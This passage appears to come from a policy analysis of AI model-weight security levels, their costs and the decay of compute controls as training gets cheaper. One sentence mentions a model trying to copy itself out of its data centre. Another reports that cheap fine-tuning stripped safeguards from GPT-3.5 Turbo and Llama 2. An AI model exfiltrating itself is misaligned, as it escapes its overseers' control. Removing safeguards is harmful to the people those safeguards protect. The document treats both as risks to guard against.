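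Even if the module protected the weights perfectly, a rival could train an imitation of the model on its answers, a method called distillation. Limiting the detail or number of answers makes this harder but also makes the product less useful.

### What developers have promised

Leading developers publish their security goals but not a verified RAND level. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, says that developers' actual levels aren't publicly stated anywhere.

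Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These include more than 100 security controls, two-person approval for access to weights, and preliminary limits on outgoing data. They mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving these protections. The policy recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry for models that could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone. According to its list of policy updates, Anthropic has also started "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

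In April 2026, Google raised its security standard for models with dangerous potential for misuse to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this level includes the protections of Security Level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The framework's previous version reserved Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

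Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model to go ahead with less than the recommended security if Google judges the model's protection adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give similar models. If every developer used such an exception, security could stay low across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

### The price of the highest level

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to need government help with secure sites and counterintelligence. The more ambitious SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

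The draft standard assumes an attacker with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The main defence is a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside one building with a physical cap on outgoing data. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. The cap could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because those sites normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. One speculative alternative in the draft is to send updates by disk once a day.

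Staff would face vetting, intensive monitoring and restrictions on which jobs they could take afterwards. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government powers.

Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would presumably buy buildings and chips that developers need anyway, but the proposal doesn't separate out the cost of security. It recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. Nevo also led the RAND study and is a senior author of the paper by Gekker and colleagues, so these estimates of time and cost aren't independent.

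### Why companies may spend too little

When a company's model weights are stolen, the company loses some of its lead, but other people may suffer most of the harm. Suppose a security programme costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the programme saves it an average of only $200 million a year, so the company has no commercial reason to pay for it. If the theft would also do $50 billion of damage to everyone else, the programme prevents $2.2 billion of expected harm a year, more than four times its cost.

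Competition makes this worse because a developer that slows its researchers with strict security may fall behind one that doesn't. A thief can also steal from a less careful company instead. Google acknowledges that its protections would reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's similar argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

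This is a good argument for a legal minimum, which would bind every developer. The American state laws on frontier AI don't set one. Governments could also share the cost, or buy AI services only from developers that pass an independent security test. Taxpayers would fund some protection for private property, but they would also get much of the benefit.

### The safety return on protecting weights

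The estimates below are judgements about theft, with R equal to 1 in each year. The first two columns cover ten developers.

| | Access control and outgoing limits | SL4 | Research on a secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on copying weights (S) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of preventing or noticing a theft in time (D) | 0.2 more than now | 0.45 more than now | 0.6 more than now |
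| Chance that this stops the harm (A) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yearly benefit if it works | 0.077 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Years of benefit | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that it is ready in time and developers use it (p) | 1 | 1 | 0.048 |
| Expected benefit | 0.077 | 0.17 | 0.035 |
| Cost | $200 million | $3.9 billion | $150 million |
| Benefit per $10 million | 0.0038 | 0.0004 | 0.0023 |

S is 0.6 because a rival can also imitate a model from its answers or steal the know-how behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can give some of it away. A is high because a working limit blocks a theft without officials having to act. The table includes no deduction for new risks because better security doesn't push a rival to build its own chips, as export controls may.

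The basic measures cost $20 million per developer, mostly for about 30 engineers. SL4 costs each developer $130 million for staff, hardware and testing, plus about $260 million a year in lost computing. The second figure assumes that SL4 reduces the output of 500,000 H100-equivalents by 3%, at $2 per chip-hour. The 3% is Petrie and Aarne's estimate for encrypting an H100's fastest links. If only the most dangerous models needed SL4 and they used a fifth of those chips, the return would roughly double to 0.0009.

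Basic measures are therefore the best place to start, but they may do little against a state. If they raised D by only 0.05 against state hackers, their return would fall to about 0.001 and they would remove only 2% of the risk. SL4 would stop more thefts, but each extra $10 million spent on reaching it would reduce risk by about a fifteenth as much as $10 million spent on basic measures.

For the research, p is based on a 0.3 increase in the chance of a working module, a 0.4 chance that it arrives in time and a 0.4 chance that developers adopt it. The estimate leaves out the cost of using the module. A 10% performance loss across the same chips would cost nearly $9 billion a year. Including that cost, weighted by p, would cut the return to about 0.0002. The research could also cost more than $150 million, since O'Brien and colleagues found doubts that progress would be cheap.

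An upper limit is easier to calculate for SL5. If facilities cost $30 billion over five years and stopped every theft of weights from the ten developers, the return would be 0.0008 per $10 million. If security accounted for only a fifth of that cost, the return would be 0.004. Real facilities would have a lower return, so SL5 makes most sense for a few models whose theft would be exceptionally dangerous.

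Protecting weights also preserves the value of other controls. Export licences had an estimated benefit of 0.11, but a barred actor that steals a comparable model gets around them. If the chance of such a theft were 30%, the benefit would fall to 0.077. Halving that chance would restore about 0.017. Adding this gain to the figures in the table would double-count harm from stolen models.

These protections do very little against a careless developer, since a company can train and release a dangerous model from a secure building. The main exception is a model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre. A limit on outgoing data would slow it as it slows a human thief.

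## How long compute controls keep working as training gets cheaper

Even if good security stops a thief from copying a model, another developer can still train an equivalent one, and doing so takes less compute every year. A control that works only against large training runs therefore weakens over time unless officials adjust it.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

If the compute needed for a given capability halves at regular intervals, then:

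**Needed compute = starting compute × 2^(−time ÷ halving time)**

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in eight months and 10²⁵ in about 27 months (3.32 halvings).

Most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The highest figure, about 60-fold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier model already had.

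| Estimate | Yearly fall in needed compute | Halving time | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end | 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Eight-month example | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fast end | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 10²⁴ |
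| Epoch AI, fast end | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 7 months | 4 × 10²² |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 3 × 10²² |

The range is this wide because the data are poor. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI also cites a critique suggesting that one of its earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast. It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Tenfold yearly progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, yet their designs look fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks better training data explain much of the difference.

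Some gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more than small ones: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If other improvements behave like this, the formula underestimates how long it will be before someone can train a dangerous model on a few chips. But none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they are weak evidence about runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

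Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run, but they don't change how many operations it needs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If efficiency also improves tenfold a year, a given capability would become about 15 times cheaper each year. One that costs $70 million to train today would cost $4.7 million in a year and about $300,000 in two. Meanwhile, the cost of the largest runs grows about 3.5-fold a year.

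The halving time may be getting shorter, because AI now does part of the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

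If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor of 1.9, a tenfold fall would take just over six months, using Epoch AI's best guess. That assumption is very uncertain because benchmark scores don't measure efficiency directly.

In the extreme case, AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this feedback loop, which occurred in 49% of simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. The loop never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow the loop. If experiments are a bottleneck, limits on compute would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

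### Doing without one large training run

A developer can save most of the compute needed to train a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The savings don't follow a steady yearly rate because they depend on which stronger models the developer can query. Blocking suspicious accounts from querying those models may therefore slow copying more than limiting the copier's chips.

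Developers can also spend more compute when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer, and this is quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of answering difficult science questions at a fixed level of accuracy falls about 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the peak speed of all AI chips grew only 2.6-fold (reported in Russian in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By this measure, a GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200, although in one test it did only about half as much as the estimate predicted. Growth should slow because the next generation is only about 2.2 times better.

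This matters for limits set in total processing performance (TPP), which measures peak speed. If a GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H200, a customer who switches to it can run about three times as many agents under the same limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that if dangerous uses take a lot of run-time compute, they may still need large clusters that governments already monitor.

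Progress in training across distant sites is harder to quantify, and there is no accepted yearly rate. It matters because small, unmonitored clusters could be combined for a large training run. Suppose a treaty leaves clusters of up to 1,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored. A hundred of them working together at half their normal efficiency could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms, ten of them could reach the same capability in that time.

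Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for traffic from training on these clusters. A lower size limit would be the most reliable of these, but it would bring many more ordinary users under surveillance.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody else needs to repeat the training. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of how long a new capability stays with the companies that reached it first.

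*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the best open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's estimates are somewhat longer. It put the average lag at four months in May, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

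Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true lag is longer than comparisons of public models can show. Anthropic, for example, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

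Open models can still be hard to run. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index used in that article, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. But a barred company or a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy 64 chips, and no compute threshold would apply to them.

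Removing an open model's safeguards takes almost no compute. Gomes cites a study in which researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by training it further on ten examples for less than $0.20. The same kind of attack worked on Llama 2, an open model.

Barnett classifies the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can find and delete every copy. A government that wants to prevent such a release has to act beforehand, through tests or a power to delay it.

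### How much time controls buy

Better algorithms also help the largest developers, who can combine them with far more compute. In 2023 Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that these developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives society some warning before it spreads. Controls on compute could then be useful even if they don't prevent the spread, as long as somebody uses the warning to prepare.

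How much warning depends on how far behind the others are in compute. Suppose a follower trains with a fixed fraction of the leader's compute and has equally good algorithms. Then:

**Lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in training compute × yearly gain in efficiency)**

Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about seven months behind. The lag would be 12 months at the low end of Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains and five months at the high end. Open models trail the frontier by similar amounts, though distillation and rented chips may also help them catch up.

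The same calculation makes action against smuggling look less valuable. If China lost the third of its AI compute that smugglers may have supplied, its best models would arrive only five or six weeks later.

Several recent models have tested the claim that the largest developers get there first:

- **GPT-5** used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI put more effort into later stages of training on a smaller model. The largest run doesn't always produce the best model, but a leading developer was still first.
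- **DeepSeek-R1**, from a Chinese company under export controls, matched a closed model that had come out 130 days earlier, by Raschka's measure.
- **Kimi K3** was 95 days behind when its weights came out, although Moonshot had only about 300 employees and far fewer chips than its American rivals.

People disagree about how Moonshot did it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed at most a little. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation clearly played a part and puts the real lag at about six months. Mowshowitz also notes that Kimi K3 was the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so it isn't a clear case of a small run matching a large one. The analyst Dylan Patel points out in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that Chinese companies can also rent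 chips abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now restricts this.

All three cases fit the claim that leading developers reach a capability first, but the others followed within months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users and that organisations should prepare for attacks.

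This is a good reason to hurry, but a few months can still matter for software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. If defenders get a comparable model several months before attackers do, they can find and fix many of these flaws first. Those months would help much less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to produce.

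The warning time won't last indefinitely. One H100 running for a year at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. By the decay formula, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could be trained on that one chip in a year's run about four years from now at Epoch AI's best guess, nine years with an eight-month halving time, or 13 years at the slow end. The 2023 podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after* gave "a decade or two" before a home computer might be enough. All these dates could be too early if some efficiency gains depend on scale. Heim hoped that, in the long term, governments and large companies would use their better models to defend everyone else.

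### Chipmaking and the wait for new mechanisms

Controls built into hardware also depend on a few companies making nearly all the chips. There is no reliable date for when this concentration will end. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking has recently risen, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Chipmaking outside China will therefore probably stay concentrated into the 2030s. China's own factories are the main exception and could supply a large share of Chinese demand much sooner.

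On Ansari's timeline, the most ambitious mechanisms need about five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. In five and a half years, the compute needed for today's capabilities would fall about 45-fold at the slow end of Epoch AI's range, 300-fold with an eight-month halving time, and 300,000-fold at Epoch's best guess. Even at the slow end, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would then need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

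These mechanisms will therefore arrive too late to contain today's capabilities, but they could still restrain the largest runs of the 2030s, which may be far bigger than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that frontier models could use about 3,000 times more training compute by 2030 if the current trend continues. The main danger in waiting is that manufacturers will sell many more chips without the mechanisms, and Barnett expects existing chips to be considerably harder to track than new ones.

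### Which controls lose value fastest

A control's total benefit depends heavily on how quickly the control weakens. If the yearly benefit halves each year, the total cannot exceed twice the first year's benefit, however long the control stays in force. If it falls by a tenth each year, the total can approach ten times the first year's benefit.

The estimates for research on guarantee processors and treaty instruments are based on five years of constant benefit. If the benefit halved each year instead, the five-year total would equal only 1.9 years of benefit at the first-year level. The return per $10 million would fall from 0.0034 to 0.0013 for guarantee processors and from 0.008 to 0.0031 for treaty instruments.

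The table shows how a tenfold fall in needed compute, perhaps a year's progress, would affect each kind of control.

| Control | Effect of a tenfold fall | Possible adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of 256 H100s | A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today needs three years instead of 31 | None for chips already sold |
| Remote-access limit | A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today needs 39 days instead of 386 | A new rule, but a tenfold cut would affect customers with only 76 H100s |
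| Satellite searches for hidden sites | A 10-megawatt site can reach today's 10²⁶ capability in 29 days instead of 9.5 months | Searches for smaller sites, at much greater cost |
| Export licences, enforcement and location checks | Rivals get more from every chip they obtain | New chip lists and software, which are fairly cheap |
| Firmware licences and meters | Each licence allows more dangerous training | Smaller allowances, with no new hardware |
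| Reporting thresholds | Models with today's capabilities can fall below the threshold, but the newest ones stay above it | A new number or an additional trigger, which is cheap |
| Protection of model weights | Others can match a stolen model sooner | Stricter protection for the newest models only |

Fixed sets lose effectiveness fastest and are the hardest to correct. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, then in two years a fixed set of 256 chips could reach the capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today in less than four months. A limit that a regulator can change by issuing a new licence is safer, even if the first version is weaker.

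Barnett argues that a treaty restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to do this research, but that would stop working once AI could do the research alone. Restrictions on research would also be far more intrusive than power meters, and a government could hide a small research team more easily than a data centre.

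Reporting thresholds are easy to change, but the right direction depends on their purpose. A threshold meant to track a particular dangerous capability has to fall as training gets cheaper, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced developers has to rise as their runs get larger. Ansari notes that the EU can update its threshold but has no automatic formula for it, and cites a recommendation to raise it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising it would make sense if the Commission kept using its power to cover individual models below the threshold.

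In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another trigger based on perplexity, which developers would report and which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that it doesn't reflect later training, and that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Perplexity also varies with the test data and with how a model divides text into tokens. It would therefore work better as an extra line on a reporting form than as a replacement for compute.

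Of these controls, securing model weights depends least on the cost of training, because a thief doesn't have to train the model. However, a stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until an open model matches it, which now takes roughly three to seven months. Developers could therefore keep their strictest security for unreleased and recently released models, and relax it for older ones once open models can do the same dangerous things.
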